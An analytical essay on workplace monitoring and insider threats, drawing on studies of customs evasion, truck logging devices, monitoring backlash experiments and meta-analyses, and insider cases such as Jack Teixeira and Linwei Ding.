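Yang compared imports from the nine countries with imports from other countries, which needed no inspection. Relative to the other countries, the share of imports arriving in shipments worth $500 to $5,000 fell by 1.7 percentage points, while the share going to export zones rose by 2.7 points. Combined use of the exemptions rose by about 1 point, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 1.5 points to a rise of 3.5. Displacement could therefore have cancelled the whole effect of the reform, although the data don't establish that it did.

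A setup cost can make total misconduct rise, which can't happen in the simple multitask model. In Yang's model, an importer who owes duty of *V* and smuggles a share *s* of its goods makes a profit of

$$Vs - cs^2 - F$$

where *F* is the cost of setting up the method and *c* determines how quickly the cost of hiding the goods grows. The most profitable share is *V*/2*c*. Suppose small shipments have no setup cost and *c* = 40, while an export zone has a setup cost of 8 and *c* = 25, all in thousands of dollars. Two importers owe duty of 20 and 40. Both start out using small shipments, and then enforcement doubles *c* for small shipments to 80.

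| | Importer owing 20 | Importer owing 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Small shipments, before enforcement | Smuggles 25%, profit 2.5 | Smuggles 50%, profit 10 |
| Small shipments, after enforcement | Smuggles 12.5%, profit 1.25 | Smuggles 25%, profit 5 |
| Export zone | Smuggles 40%, loss of 4 | Smuggles 80%, profit 8 |

Enforcement works on the smaller importer, which keeps using small shipments and halves its smuggling. The larger one moves to a zone and smuggles 80% of its goods instead of 50%. It hadn't moved earlier because its profit was 10 from small shipments, compared with 8 in the zone.

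The same could happen with staff. An employee who occasionally steals small things won't spend weeks arranging a hidden route, so monitoring the obvious one may be enough. Someone planning to sell a company's most valuable files might spend that time, and could then take more than she first intended.

### Where the monitoring visibly stops

Displacement is easier when people know exactly what the monitoring covers. Philippine importers knew the exact limit. When the government lowered it to $2,500 in May 1990, the share of goods from the nine countries arriving in shipments declared just below $2,500 rose sharply. When the limit dropped to $500 that November, the share just below $2,500 fell just as sharply. Imports from other countries showed neither change. The government had announced both limits without warning, so importers must have adapted within months.

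In Indonesia, the audit agency sent each village team a letter setting out what it would examine. The letter may have encouraged honest accounting, but it also let officials work out that nobody would check the list of workers.

Electronic logs in American trucks also had a clearly limited purpose. From December 2017, the US Department of Transportation required nearly all semi-trucks to carry devices that record how long drivers work. The devices were meant to stop tired drivers from working longer than the law allows, which was easy to hide in a paper logbook, rather than to catch speeding.

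The University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices* describes how Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021) used four million roadside inspections to compare small haulage firms with eight large ones that had installed the devices years earlier. At firms with a single truck, violations of the limits on hours fell by 43% after the rule took effect, while violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely, rose by 26%. The drop in hours violations partly depended on enforcement. MHL News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?* reports the researchers' finding that the most serious hours violations fell by about 36% at first and by more than 50% once inspectors enforced the rule strictly.

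A vague boundary should have the opposite effect, for the same reason that offenders avoid streets next to a police crackdown. If staff know that the company records some of its systems but not which ones, they may behave as though it records all of them. An employer can therefore announce that monitoring exists without saying which systems it covers. This also supports the US task force's advice to tell very few people what triggers an alert. Vagueness helps less against staff who run the monitoring, or who test it first with something harmless.

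The boundary between monitored and unmonitored channels was clear in all three settings, so displacement was probably greater than an employer would see if staff were unsure what it monitors.

### The strength of the motive

People are more likely to look for another route when they have more to gain from it. In Yang's data, products with higher duties shifted more to export zones. For a product with a typical volume of imports, a tariff 10 percentage points higher went with an additional shift of about 1.6% of imports from small shipments to the zones. This is also good evidence that importers were avoiding duty and not just the nuisance of an inspection, which would be much the same whatever the tariff.

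Truck drivers had a different motive for speeding. Many earn more when they cover more miles, and the logs limited how long they could drive, so speeding became more valuable as one of the few remaining ways to cover the same distance. Monitoring can therefore increase the reward for a substitute as well as making the original violation riskier. An employer that strictly limits staff to approved tools without changing their deadlines could similarly give them more reason to use unapproved ones.

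Misconduct can also rise in an unmonitored area without moving there from a monitored one. For *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, Belot and Schröder (2013) hired 91 students to identify 780 euro coins each. The students could earn €20. They took the coins home and chose a time to return them the next day. One group had no checks on its work. The researchers told the other two groups that they would check one of each student's four boxes. In one of these groups, more than ten mistakes in the checked box would cost the student €1, and in the other, more than two would cost €15.

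| | No checks | Checks, €1 penalty | Checks, €15 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of mistakes | 10.2 | 10.0 | 6.9 |
| Average delay in minutes | 0.8 | 4.6 | 9.8 |
| Students who stole coins | 3 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 3 of 31 |

After adjustment for differences between students, the €15 penalty reduced mistakes by about 40%, and the €1 penalty had no effect. But students in both monitored groups were about 35 percentage points more likely to return the coins late. The 2016 journal version of *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring* reports the same pattern.

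Students facing the €1 penalty were late too, although they made no fewer mistakes than the unmonitored group and reported working for about as long. This fits badly with the multitask explanation, in which students were late because they worked more carefully. Belot and Schröder think students were retaliating for the lack of trust, and chose lateness because it carried no penalty. If so, the lateness is backlash, which would need a different remedy from displacement. Monitoring punctuality as well might reduce lateness, but it could also give students another reason to feel distrusted.

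The delays averaged only a few minutes, and the monitored students also had the nuisance of returning later for the rest of their pay. The theft result is even less informative, because with three thieves among 30 students, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%. Monitoring could have changed theft a great deal without the experiment detecting it.

### When displacement wipes out the gain

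Partial displacement can still leave an employer better off, as long as the violations that move don't become much more harmful. Suppose staff commit 40 violations a year through a company's main server. The company notices 80% of them and limits the damage to $1,000 each. Those it misses cost $10,000 each, so the average violation costs $2,800. After the company announces closer monitoring of the server, 10 violations a year still happen there, 15 move to another channel, and 15 don't happen at all. Assume the company still notices 80% of the violations on the server.

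| | Violations | Violations noticed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the announcement | 40 | 32 | $112,000 |
| After, if the company notices 80% on the other channel | 25 | 20 | $70,000 |
| After, if the company notices 10% on the other channel | 25 | 9.5 | $164,500 |

If the other channel is just as visible, the company saves $42,000 a year despite the displacement. If it notices only 10% of violations there, each one costs an average of $9,100, and total losses rise by 47% even though staff commit fewer violations. The company's records would then be badly misleading, since the number of violations it notices falls by about 70%.

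Monitoring reduces losses only if

$$\text{share displaced} < \frac{\text{average harm on the monitored route}}{\text{average harm on the alternative}}$$

Here the limit is 2,800 ÷ 9,100, or about 31%. If more than about nine of the 30 violations moved to the less visible channel, the company would lose more than before, even without counting the cost of monitoring.

The Indonesian audits probably passed this test, because the cut in missing spending was large and giving a paid job to an official's cousin did the village less harm than losing the money. The Philippine reform failed it. Yang estimates that between December 1990 and February 1992 the reform recovered $21.9 million in duty from small shipments but lost $33.3 million in duty to the export zones. After inspection fees, the government was $36.8 million worse off. Displacement was only part of the problem, because inspecting the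 small shipments cost $28.0 million, more than the duty recovered from them.

The unsafe driving that replaced hours violations may have been worse than the violations themselves, since research has linked fatal truck crashes more strongly to unsafe driving than to fatigue. The Department of Transportation had predicted that the logs would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year. The logs did reduce hours violations, but crashes at small firms did not fall and may have risen. The trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking reports that crashes increased by 11.6% for the smallest firms and 9% for those with two to 20 trucks.

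New monitoring can also make other people less vigilant. Olken had invited villagers in some places to meetings where officials accounted for the money, and on average this did little to reduce missing spending. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) re-analysed the experiment in *Monitoring Corruption* and found that the villagers' involvement greatly reduced missing spending where an audit was not certain, but that the effect disappeared where one was. Villagers may have left the job to the auditors. If co-workers respond to a session recorder in the same way, they could stop watching for misconduct that the recorder can't capture.

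An employer can check for displacement only if it knows how much misconduct occurred through other channels beforehand. Before it announces monitoring of one channel, it should start measuring the most likely substitutes, including types of misconduct that its security team doesn't normally handle, such as expense fraud. It should keep measuring them for at least as long as someone would need to set up a new route.

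## When monitoring increases misconduct

Monitoring can also cause backlash, in which staff behave worse in ways unrelated to finding a new route to misconduct. The students in Belot and Schröder's coin experiment who returned late after learning of the checks may be an example. Even a low rate of backlash could matter, because monitoring can annoy all staff but deter only those tempted to break the rules.

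Suppose 20 of a company's 1,000 staff would steal something this year, and monitoring deters half of them. If it also pushes just over 1% of the other 980 into misconduct, the number of people breaking the rules doesn't fall.

### Resentment, distrust and responsibility

An accountant who has always locked client files away at night, although nobody checks, might behave worse after her firm installs software that logs everything she does on her computer. There are at least three possible reasons.

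An employee might resent monitoring software because she dislikes losing her freedom or thinks the firm is treating her unfairly, and get even by padding her expenses. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) describes such retaliation as a way to restore equity when employees see monitoring as a breach of their relationship with the employer.

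Monitoring can also weaken an employee's motivation without making her angry. If she locked up files because she liked being someone the firm could trust, and she now concludes that it doesn't trust her, she may do only what the firm requires. Economists call this crowding out. The firm mostly loses good conduct that it never paid for.

Monitoring might also make an employee feel less responsible for what she does. Once the firm watches everything, she may come to see preventing wrongdoing as the firm's job and stop asking herself whether an act is wrong.

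These explanations suggest different remedies. A fair process should reduce resentment, but it might not restore an employee's sense of responsibility if the firm still leaves her no decisions to make. The likely victims also differ. Resentment should lead to misconduct against the employer, whereas an employee who feels less responsible might just as easily cheat a client.

### Cheating under surveillance

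*Stripped of agency* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known evidence that monitoring can backfire. It argues that monitoring weakens employees' sense of agency, the feeling that their actions are their own choice, which makes it easier for them to act against their own moral standards.

*Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2022), an article for managers, describes a survey and an experiment. In the survey of more than 100 American employees, those who were monitored were more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions, damage property, steal office equipment and work slowly on purpose.

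In the experiment, the researchers gave 200 other American employees a series of tasks and told half of them that they were under electronic surveillance. Everyone then had a chance to cheat, and those told about the surveillance were more likely to cheat.

Employees who felt fairly treated by their employer were less likely to lose their sense of agency when monitored, and so less likely to respond by breaking rules. Thiel and colleagues expect monitoring to somewhat weaken people's sense of responsibility even at a fair employer.

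The experiment is the stronger evidence, because the researchers decided who heard about the surveillance. But with about 100 people in each half, the margin of error on a difference in cheating rates could be as large as 14 percentage points, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. It was also a weak test of deterrence, because people caught cheating on a one-off research task don't lose a salary or a reputation. They have little to lose however likely they are to be caught. An experiment like this can detect backlash, but it can't show whether backlash would outweigh deterrence in a real job.

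### What control costs a trusting employer

Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, tested the distrust explanation with a two-player game in which a "principal" acts as the employer and an "agent" acts as the worker. The agent starts with 120 points and chooses how many to give to the principal, who receives two points for each one given. Before the agent chooses, the principal can set a minimum or leave the choice free. Under standard theory, the principal should always set a minimum, because a purely selfish agent would give exactly that amount, and nothing if left free.

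Most agents gave less when the principal controlled them by setting a minimum. When the principal could set a minimum of 5 points, agents gave an average of about 25 if left free and 12 if controlled. When the possible minimum was 20, they gave about 17 if left free and 25 if controlled, because the increase the minimum forced from selfish agents was larger than the decrease from the others. Control therefore did the most harm when it was weak. Most agents who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom.

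This suggests that a token control could be worse for an employer than either a serious one or none. The €1 penalty in Belot and Schröder's experiment fits that pattern.

The game differs from workplace monitoring in two ways. A minimum makes low effort impossible, whereas an employee whose sessions are recorded can still misbehave and be caught. And an agent who gives 12 points instead of 25 has broken no rule. The experiment is good evidence that control can make workers less generous, but it doesn't show that control makes them more likely to steal.

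### Factory workers who hid their shortcuts

In *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) studied a mobile phone factory in southern China with 14,000 workers, where managers could see across floors the length of several football fields. He placed three Chinese-born students on the assembly lines as ordinary workers. Only three people at the factory knew who they were. For a month, the students used their breaks to record what they had seen.

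The students' new colleagues immediately taught them the official way to do the job, for when a manager or customer was nearby, and a faster way for the rest of the time. In one task, workers were supposed to fit metal covers to circuit boards and then put a barcode sticker on each. They preferred to put the stickers on the covers beforehand, which one student estimated was at least four times faster. They also cut the fingertips off their protective gloves and added extra people at busy stations, who had to leave when visitors came. One worker wrote 240 on the hourly production board every hour, regardless of the actual count.

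The workers earned a flat rate per shift, so they gained little from working faster. They said they hid their methods because explaining them to managers was more trouble than it was worth. The open floor helped them hide, since they could see a manager coming from far away and tell his rank from the colour of his hat.

Bernstein then hung curtains around two of the sixteen lines for five months. Each line had a day crew and a night crew, so four crews worked behind curtains and 28 in the open. Output of defect-free devices behind the curtains rose by as much as 10 to 15%. He estimated the average gain over the other crews at between 7% and 12%, depending on the model. The night crews thought the curtains were for something the day shift was doing, which makes it unlikely that they worked harder because they felt studied.

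Managers still monitored the curtained lines. Engineers could follow each line's output electronically, and the company kept measuring defects. The curtains removed only the visible watching of how people worked, so the result doesn't prove that monitoring backfires. The curtains also reduced interruptions and, according to the workers, made each line feel more like a team, so privacy may not explain the whole gain.

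The workers broke fewer rules while someone watched them. Because some of the rules were bad, observation deterred useful improvements along with other rule-breaking.

The risk for security is less direct. Staff who routinely hide harmless shortcuts get practice at concealment, and they learn to warn each other when a manager approaches. A thief could use the same habits and warnings. Managers can also take part. Bernstein cites an older study in which managers ordered to make surprise inspections telephoned ahead with the time and route. An employer that wants its monitoring to expose theft should therefore fix the rules that honest staff have to break to do their work.

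### How large the average effect is

Siegel and colleagues pooled 70 independent samples on electronic monitoring in a meta-analysis, which can show whether results like Thiel's are typical. They looked at job satisfaction, stress, performance and "counterproductive work behaviour", which means voluntary acts against an organisation's rules or interests, from surfing the web at work to humiliating a colleague.

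The last column of the table restates each correlation as the number of times in 100 that a random monitored employee would score higher than a random unmonitored one. The calculation assumes that an employer monitors half of its staff and that scores follow a bell curve. If monitoring and scores were unrelated, the number would be 50.

| Outcome | Samples | Correlation with monitoring (95% confidence interval) | Variation accounted for | Monitored employee scores higher, per 100 pairs |
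|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterproductive behaviour | 11 | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.16) | 0.8% | 55 |
| Stress | 34 | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) | 1.2% | 56 |
| Job satisfaction | 16 | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) | 1.0% | 44 |
| Performance | 32 | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03) | 0.01% | 49 |

These relationships are small. If you knew only that one of two employees worked under monitoring, guessing that the monitored one behaved worse would be right 55% of the time instead of 50%. Siegel and colleagues reply that small effects can add up when people work under monitoring for many years. That seems reasonable for stress but is less obvious for theft, where a company mostly cares about a few serious acts.

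Siegel and colleagues estimate that the true correlation between monitoring and counterproductive behaviour varies widely between studies, with a standard deviation of 0.16, nearly twice the average correlation. If the true correlations follow a bell curve, monitoring would be associated with *less* misconduct in more than a quarter of settings. One of the more precise samples did find a strong relationship in that direction. The effect of monitoring on misconduct may therefore differ between settings.

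*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) is a draft covering 73 samples and 17,512 people. It found that monitoring had a higher correlation with stress (0.19) and almost none with satisfaction (−0.02). The correlation with task performance was 0.11, but the version published in 2023, which covered more studies, found no evidence that monitoring improves performance. The draft's main results do not include a separate estimate for misconduct, so Siegel and colleagues' 0.09 is the most relevant figure for whether monitoring increases misconduct.

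The misconduct figure has a weaker basis than those for the other three outcomes. Siegel and colleagues preregistered their analysis of those three, but added misconduct after a reviewer suggested it. All the measures were employees' reports about themselves or their co-workers, and only one study took place in a laboratory. The meta-analysis also includes work by Thiel's team, so it doesn't independently confirm their results.

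### Which way the correlation runs

We would expect monitoring and misconduct to be positively correlated if employers monitor more closely where misconduct is common. Suppose warehouse staff commit 10 violations per 100 people each year and office staff commit 4. The company starts monitoring the warehouse, and violations there fall to 8. A survey would then find twice as much misconduct among monitored staff as among unmonitored staff, even though monitoring had reduced it by a fifth.

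Misconduct can also affect how employees answer questions about monitoring. An employee whose manager has caught her breaking rules will be very aware of the cameras, while a colleague who has never been in trouble may hardly notice them.

Modest confounding could produce a correlation of 0.09. If some feature of a job, such as how little freedom it allows, had a correlation of 0.3 with both monitoring and misconduct, that alone would create a correlation of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 between the two, even if monitoring had no effect on anyone. Such confounding is quite plausible because monitoring is easiest in simple, repetitive jobs, which often also have low pay and high turnover.

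The other correlations give a rough check on the resentment explanation. To combine results properly, Siegel and colleagues looked up how their outcomes relate to each other in a large research database. Stress had a correlation of 0.27 with counterproductive behaviour, and satisfaction had one of −0.19. If monitoring affected misconduct only by making people stressed and dissatisfied, the correlation should be about

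$$0.11 \times 0.27 + (-0.10) \times (-0.19) \approx 0.05$$

The sum should be a little lower, because stressed people also tend to be dissatisfied and the sum counts that overlap twice. So unhappiness at work would explain at most about half of the 0.09. The rest could come from a weaker sense of responsibility, as Thiel's team would expect, or from employers monitoring the places with more misconduct. It could also be chance, since the confidence interval for the 0.09 extends down to 0.02.

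Thiel's experiment rules out the possibility that misconduct prompted the monitoring, but it measured cheating on small tasks. Most of the evidence that monitoring increases theft from employers is still correlational.

### Long breaks and stolen files

Studies of backlash count very different acts as misconduct. Thiel told Brink News that the "employee deviance" he studies ranges from sabotage and theft to lateness and not working hard. Taking an unapproved break violates a rule, but it doesn't show that an employee is willing to sell a customer list. A study that counts both acts in one measure can find a clear increase in "deviance" that consists almost entirely of breaks.

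The difference greatly affects an employer's losses. In the company with 1,000 staff, monitoring deterred 10 thefts and provoked about 10 people into misconduct. If each theft would have cost $20,000 and each provoked employee wastes $500 of working time, the company is $195,000 better off before paying for the monitoring. One resentful employee who leaked a client database could cost the company more than that, but none of these studies estimates how often monitoring provokes misconduct that serious.

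The purpose of the monitoring probably matters as well. A bank that counts its clerks' keystrokes all day is judging how hard they work. A bank that films its vault is protecting something everyone agrees needs protection, and it records clerks only while they are there. Filming the vault implies little about whether the bank trusts any particular clerk, and clerks still make most of their own decisions, so all three explanations predict less backlash.

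Ravid and colleagues offer some support for this. The correlation with employees' attitudes was −0.20 for monitoring aimed at performance, profit or loss prevention and −0.27 for monitoring with no stated purpose, though the second estimate was very imprecise. For administrative and safety monitoring, which includes protecting an organisation from harm, it was 0.05. But that estimate rests on three studies. The draft also groups loss prevention with performance appraisal, so its results can't show whether cameras used to catch thieves affect attitudes differently from software that ranks typists.

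The research also focuses heavily on productivity. Most of the studies pooled by Siegel and colleagues took place in call centres or laboratories. Siegel and colleagues excluded studies of electronic monitoring of hand-washing in hospitals because hand-washing is a single, well-defined behaviour. Copying a restricted file is too, so the excluded studies may resemble session recording more closely than some of the included ones do. The hand-washing results from Staats and colleagues suggest that this kind of monitoring improves compliance while it lasts.

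### What supporters of monitoring can answer

Supporters can cite studies that measured misconduct without asking employees about it. Flagged theft fell when restaurants installed monitoring software, and fundraisers invented more pledges when head office appeared to stop checking. If backlash were usually stronger than deterrence, we would expect the opposite results. Servers with no record of theft also became less likely to leave their restaurants, which is evidence against widespread resentment.

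These studies can't rule out backlash in behavior the employer didn't measure. For example, a waiter could stop stealing from the till and start being rude to customers. The studies do suggest that monitoring is unlikely to increase the misconduct it covers, at least where getting caught has consequences.

Supporters can also question whether staff find monitoring unfair in the first place. In Ravid and colleagues' draft, its correlation with perceived fairness was −0.04, with a confidence interval from −0.16 to 0.09. On average, then, monitored employees thought their employers about as fair as other employees did. Since fairness weakened the effect that Thiel's team found, many employers may already have some protection against it. (The average could also combine workplaces where monitoring seems very unfair with others where staff welcome it, for instance because a recording can clear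 someone of a false accusation.)

Employers can choose how they monitor. Ravid and colleagues found that staff have better attitudes when monitoring is more transparent and less invasive. In *An expanded view on electronic monitoring* (2025), Siegel, König and Jörg tested whether monitoring's effect on well-being depends on the purpose employees see in it and on whether they had a say in it. The study looked at well-being, not theft, so it is still an assumption that better attitudes lead to less misconduct.

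An employer can be transparent about monitoring and still follow the advice to keep staff unsure about exactly what it monitors. It can explain why it records sessions, who may watch the recordings, how long it keeps them and how an employee can challenge an accusation. These details give a thief little help, and the employer can disclose them without revealing which actions trigger an alert.

Feedback involves a harder trade-off, because questions that show staff somebody reads the logs could also add to their stress. Siegel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.27 between monitoring and stress when the system gave employees feedback, compared with −0.02 when it didn't. Only four samples had feedback, and an occasional question about a file is less tiresome than comments on a call-centre worker's speed. Still, employers who ask such questions should keep them rare and polite and make clear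 that an innocent explanation will end the matter.

### Organisational support as an alternative

In *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (2016), Andrew Moore and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute argue that employers rely too much on restricting, watching and punishing staff, and that doing this to excess can make the insider threat worse. They say employers should also give staff reasons to want to protect the organisation. They consider three: engagement with the work, good relationships with colleagues, and perceived organisational support, which is employees' belief that the organisation values their work and cares about their well-being.

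They treat organisational support as the foundation. An employer can provide it through fair treatment, recognition and managers who help when something goes wrong. Their own evidence was exploratory. It came from past insider cases and a small survey of organisations, in which support had the clearest link with less insider misconduct.

Larger studies of ordinary misconduct support the general idea. QIC-WD's *Counterproductive Work Behavior*, a research summary for child-welfare agencies, cites a 2021 meta-analysis by Mackey and colleagues. In it, counterproductive behaviour was less common among employees who perceived more support and justice, and among those who were more committed, engaged and satisfied. It was more common among employees who experienced job insecurity, burnout or ostracism by colleagues. The fundraisers' opinions of their employer fit this pattern.

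These correlations between support and misconduct can't show cause and effect, so they deserve as much caution as Thiel's survey on monitoring. Someone who steals from her employer may decide afterwards that the employer deserved it, and a manager is unlikely to support an employee he suspects. A convincing test would randomly assign some departments to a programme that improves how managers treat staff, then measure misconduct independently.

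Moore and colleagues present support as a complement to monitoring, and under the model of crime as a choice, the two might strengthen each other. In the earlier example, an employee who is caught faces a formal penalty of 200 and an informal loss of 300. Suppose better treatment raises the informal loss to 400, because she now has a job and colleagues she would hate to lose. With a 5% chance of getting caught, her expected loss rises by 5, from 25 to 30. With a 10% chance, it rises by 10, from 50 to 60, so the same improvement in treatment deters her twice as much.

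Support can also reduce the need for monitoring. If fewer people want to steal, reviewers have fewer thefts to find, and a company might reasonably spend less on review. But support can't replace monitoring altogether. It leaves no record of who copied a file, can't stop a transfer that is under way, and does little to deter a person who took the job to steal.

The order in which an employer introduces monitoring and support for staff may matter. Staff who already think the company treats them fairly have less reason to see monitoring as an insult. If the company announces a wellness programme a week after installing cameras, staff will probably see it as an apology. An employer planning to monitor a sensitive system could first survey staff anonymously about how fairly they feel treated, then repeat the survey after monitoring starts. If the answers get much worse, the employer should look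 for misconduct outside the monitored system before concluding that the monitoring has worked.

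## Which insiders can be deterred

Deterrability is how much the risk of being caught affects a person's decision whether to commit misconduct. It depends on the person's situation as well as their character, so an engineer who is easy to deter might become hard to deter after a competitor offers her a job. For someone who took the job to steal, a session recorder may be no more effective a deterrent than treating employees well.

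Misconduct stops being worthwhile when the chance of getting caught exceeds the gain divided by the loss from being caught. This break-even chance varies greatly between insiders. The figures below are invented, and motives such as revenge are converted to the amount of money the person would value equally.

| Insider | Gain | Loss if caught | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious employee who opens a file | $100 | $100,000 | 0.1% |
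| Departing employee who takes work along | $30,000 | $300,000 | 10% |
| Aggrieved employee who expects dismissal anyway | $20,000 | $50,000 | 40% |
| Leaker acting on principle | $400,000 | $500,000 | 80% |
| Employee recruited by a foreign state | $1,000,000 | $800,000 | 125% |

In the earlier example, a company that reviewed 2% of its recordings had about a 0.9% chance of catching a single act, and reviewing all of them raised that to 43%. If staff knew those odds, a 0.9% risk would stop only the curious employee. A 43% risk would also stop the departing employee and, just barely, the aggrieved one. Even certain detection would not stop the recruited employee, because she would still come out ahead.

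More monitoring changes the minds only of people whose break-even chance of getting caught lies between the old perceived risk and the new one. Raising the risk from 0.9% to 43% makes no difference to the curious employee, because 0.9% was already enough to deter her. The calculation also assumes that people weigh the risk of getting caught, but someone who is furious, or who doesn't think of the act as wrong, may never do so.

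### Curious and departing employees

A curious employee wants to know a colleague's salary, for example, or how an unreleased model performed in testing. She gains very little by looking, and she probably assumes that it is harmless or that nobody reads the access logs. Monitoring should deter her effectively once she believes that somebody reads them. In the hospital trial, one email about one patient's record almost ended repeat violations, although some staff may simply have learned the rule.

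The departing employee takes code, documents or a customer list to help in his next job. He may feel that work he produced is partly his. Resigning removes his fear of dismissal, but he could lose the new job, and his old employer can sue him, as X.AI sued its former researcher. He has time to weigh these risks, so he should be fairly easy to deter if he knows before he resigns that someone will check what he copied.

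Checking every leaver also takes little time. If a tenth of a company's staff leave each year, their final months make up less than 1% of all recordings (10% × 1/12), and reviewing them takes less than half the time that the company in the example already spends on random review. This check misses a patient thief, who copies what he wants well before his final month.

### Employees with a grievance or a cause

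An employee who wants to get even, for instance after losing a promotion, may be too angry to think about risk, and the threat of dismissal won't deter her if she expects to be dismissed anyway. Even so, resentment doesn't make people indifferent to checks. The fundraisers with a poor opinion of their employer reacted more strongly than their colleagues when the company appeared to stop checking, which suggests that the checks had been restraining them. Those fundraisers committed small frauds and wanted to keep their jobs, so someone planning to delete a database on her last day may respond very differently.

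Leakers acting on principle want the public, a journalist or a regulator to know something, and some expect to be identified and accept it. Edward Snowden, the contractor who disclosed US surveillance programmes in 2013, named himself within days of the first news stories, though he had already left the country. Monitoring mostly affects when and how people like him leak.

Many people with a cause still prefer not to be named. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, relies on five unnamed people who said OpenAI staff had raised security concerns with company leaders and the board. Some of those staff came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. The sources' anonymity suggests that they cared about the consequences of being identified, although talking to a reporter about old complaints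 is very different from copying files.

Employers can also respond to complaints so that a leak would achieve less, which may be more effective than raising the risk of leaking. Deterring every leaker would be a bad goal because the law protects some disclosures, and monitoring that deters theft may also deter employees from reporting dangers to a regulator.

### Recruited and coerced employees

The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), a research group in the US Department of Defense, has collected cases of Americans who spied from 1947 onwards. In *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008), Katherine Herbig found that two thirds of the spies since 1990 had volunteered rather than been approached by a foreign agency, and that 80% had received no payment. Divided loyalties had become a more common motive. Herbig also found that 37% had no security clearance, so monitoring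 only staff with clearances would have missed them.

These findings cut both ways for deterrence. A volunteer chooses the moment to act, so he has time to weigh the risk, and a person who expects no money can't be comparing a fortune with a prison term. But an employer or court also can't cancel out loyalty to another country with a larger fine. (Some of the unpaid spies may have expected money and been arrested before they received it.)

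US intelligence agencies interviewed imprisoned spies for a study called Project Slammer. Its interim report, from 1990, describes spies who found security easy to get around and took this as a sign that the information couldn't be very important. If that is right, visible monitoring might discourage spying partly by showing staff that the employer takes the information seriously. But these accounts come from prisoners, who have a reason to play down what they did.

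Coerced employees are the hardest to deter. If a foreign government threatens an employee's parents, her employer may have no penalty that outweighs their safety. Known monitoring could still help her indirectly, because she can truthfully tell the people threatening her that the company would notice if she copied anything. They may not want to waste a well-placed insider on a theft that will fail. She also needs a way to ask the company for help without losing her job for it.

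An insider recruited by a foreign state has less to lose from getting caught if that state will take him in, and the threat of prison does little to deter him if he can leave quickly. In the Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*, prosecutors alleged that two Twitter employees had passed user data to Saudi officials, including data on dissidents. A jury convicted Abouammo in August 2022. The other man, Ali Alzabarah, had flown to Saudi Arabia in 2015, the day after Twitter confronted him, and never stood trial.

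### The critical path

People can move between these kinds. *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (Shaw and Sellers, 2015) describes how past insiders tended to arrive at a hostile act. They start with predispositions, such as a history of breaking rules or trouble getting along with others, and then come under stress at work, at home or over money. They behave in ways that worry colleagues, and the organisation responds badly or not at all. Risk accumulates along the way, although the steps don't always come in this order and good support can interrupt them.

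Suppose an engineer who takes offence easily is passed over for promotion during a divorce. He starts arguing with colleagues and opening files unrelated to his project. At first, he would lose $300,000 if caught stealing something worth $20,000 to him, so he would be deterred if the chance of being caught were above about 7%. Once he is sure that his manager wants him gone, the job is worth little to him and he would lose only $50,000, so the chance would have to be above 40%. Monitoring that would have deterred him a few months earlier may no longer do so.

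The organisation's response is therefore the step that matters most for deterrence. *Implications of the critical pathway to insider risk for current personnel security* lists "maladaptive" responses that failed to deter insiders as a recurring part of the pattern. An employer can fail by ignoring the warning signs or by overreacting, for example by dismissing an angry employee on the spot without first removing his access.

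### Jack Teixeira and warnings without consequences

Jack Teixeira was a junior airman who maintained computer networks for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. In 2022 and 2023 he shared classified information with people he knew on the chat platform Discord. He pleaded guilty in March 2024 and received a 15-year sentence that November. He seems to have wanted to impress his online friends, so he doesn't fit neatly into any of the five kinds.

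His colleagues noticed his behavior well before the leaks became public, and he continued to leak after superiors warned him. According to Air Force memos that prosecutors filed in court, a supervisor told him in September 2022 to stop taking notes on classified material. In October, superiors ordered him to stop his "deep dives" into intelligence. Early in 2023, a colleague again saw him reading material unrelated to his job.

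The Air Force inspector general reported in December 2023 that members of Jack Teixeira's unit, including its leaders, had known of as many as four instances of his questionable behaviour. Three people understood that they had a duty to report him to security officials but intentionally didn't. Some of those who knew the most feared that the officials would "overreact". The inspector general also found that night-shift staff could work alone for hours and that their printing wasn't monitored. The Air Force disciplined 15 people.

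The learning model from the discussion of perceived risk may explain why Teixeira went on. Each warning showed him that someone was watching, but also that getting noticed led to nothing worse than an awkward conversation. The hospital employees, by contrast, got an email announcing an investigation. Teixeira may also have given the risk little thought. The FBI alleged that in April 2023, as the leak became news, he used his government computer to search intelligence reports for the word "leak", on a system that logged his searches.

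The inspector general concluded that if colleagues had come forward, security officials would probably have restricted his access and shortened the leaks by several months. This conclusion is about removing an insider, and nobody tested whether a serious penalty in September 2022 would have deterred him.

### Linwei Ding and the unread logs

The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, shows that monitoring may matter little when nobody examines the right records. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), while Ding worked at Google the company logged staff activity on its network, including transfers to cloud storage, and software and human analysts regularly checked for signs of malicious behaviour. Ding had signed an agreement to keep Google's information confidential, and Google trained its staff to protect trade secrets.

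Prosecutors alleged that he nonetheless uploaded more than 1,000 files between May 2022 and May 2023, using a method that helped him avoid immediate detection. Google noticed a separate upload in December 2023, while he was in China. He told an investigator that he had only wanted evidence of his work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Three weeks later, Google learned that he had presented himself at a Beijing investor conference as the head of a start-up, and only then searched his network history and found the earlier uploads.

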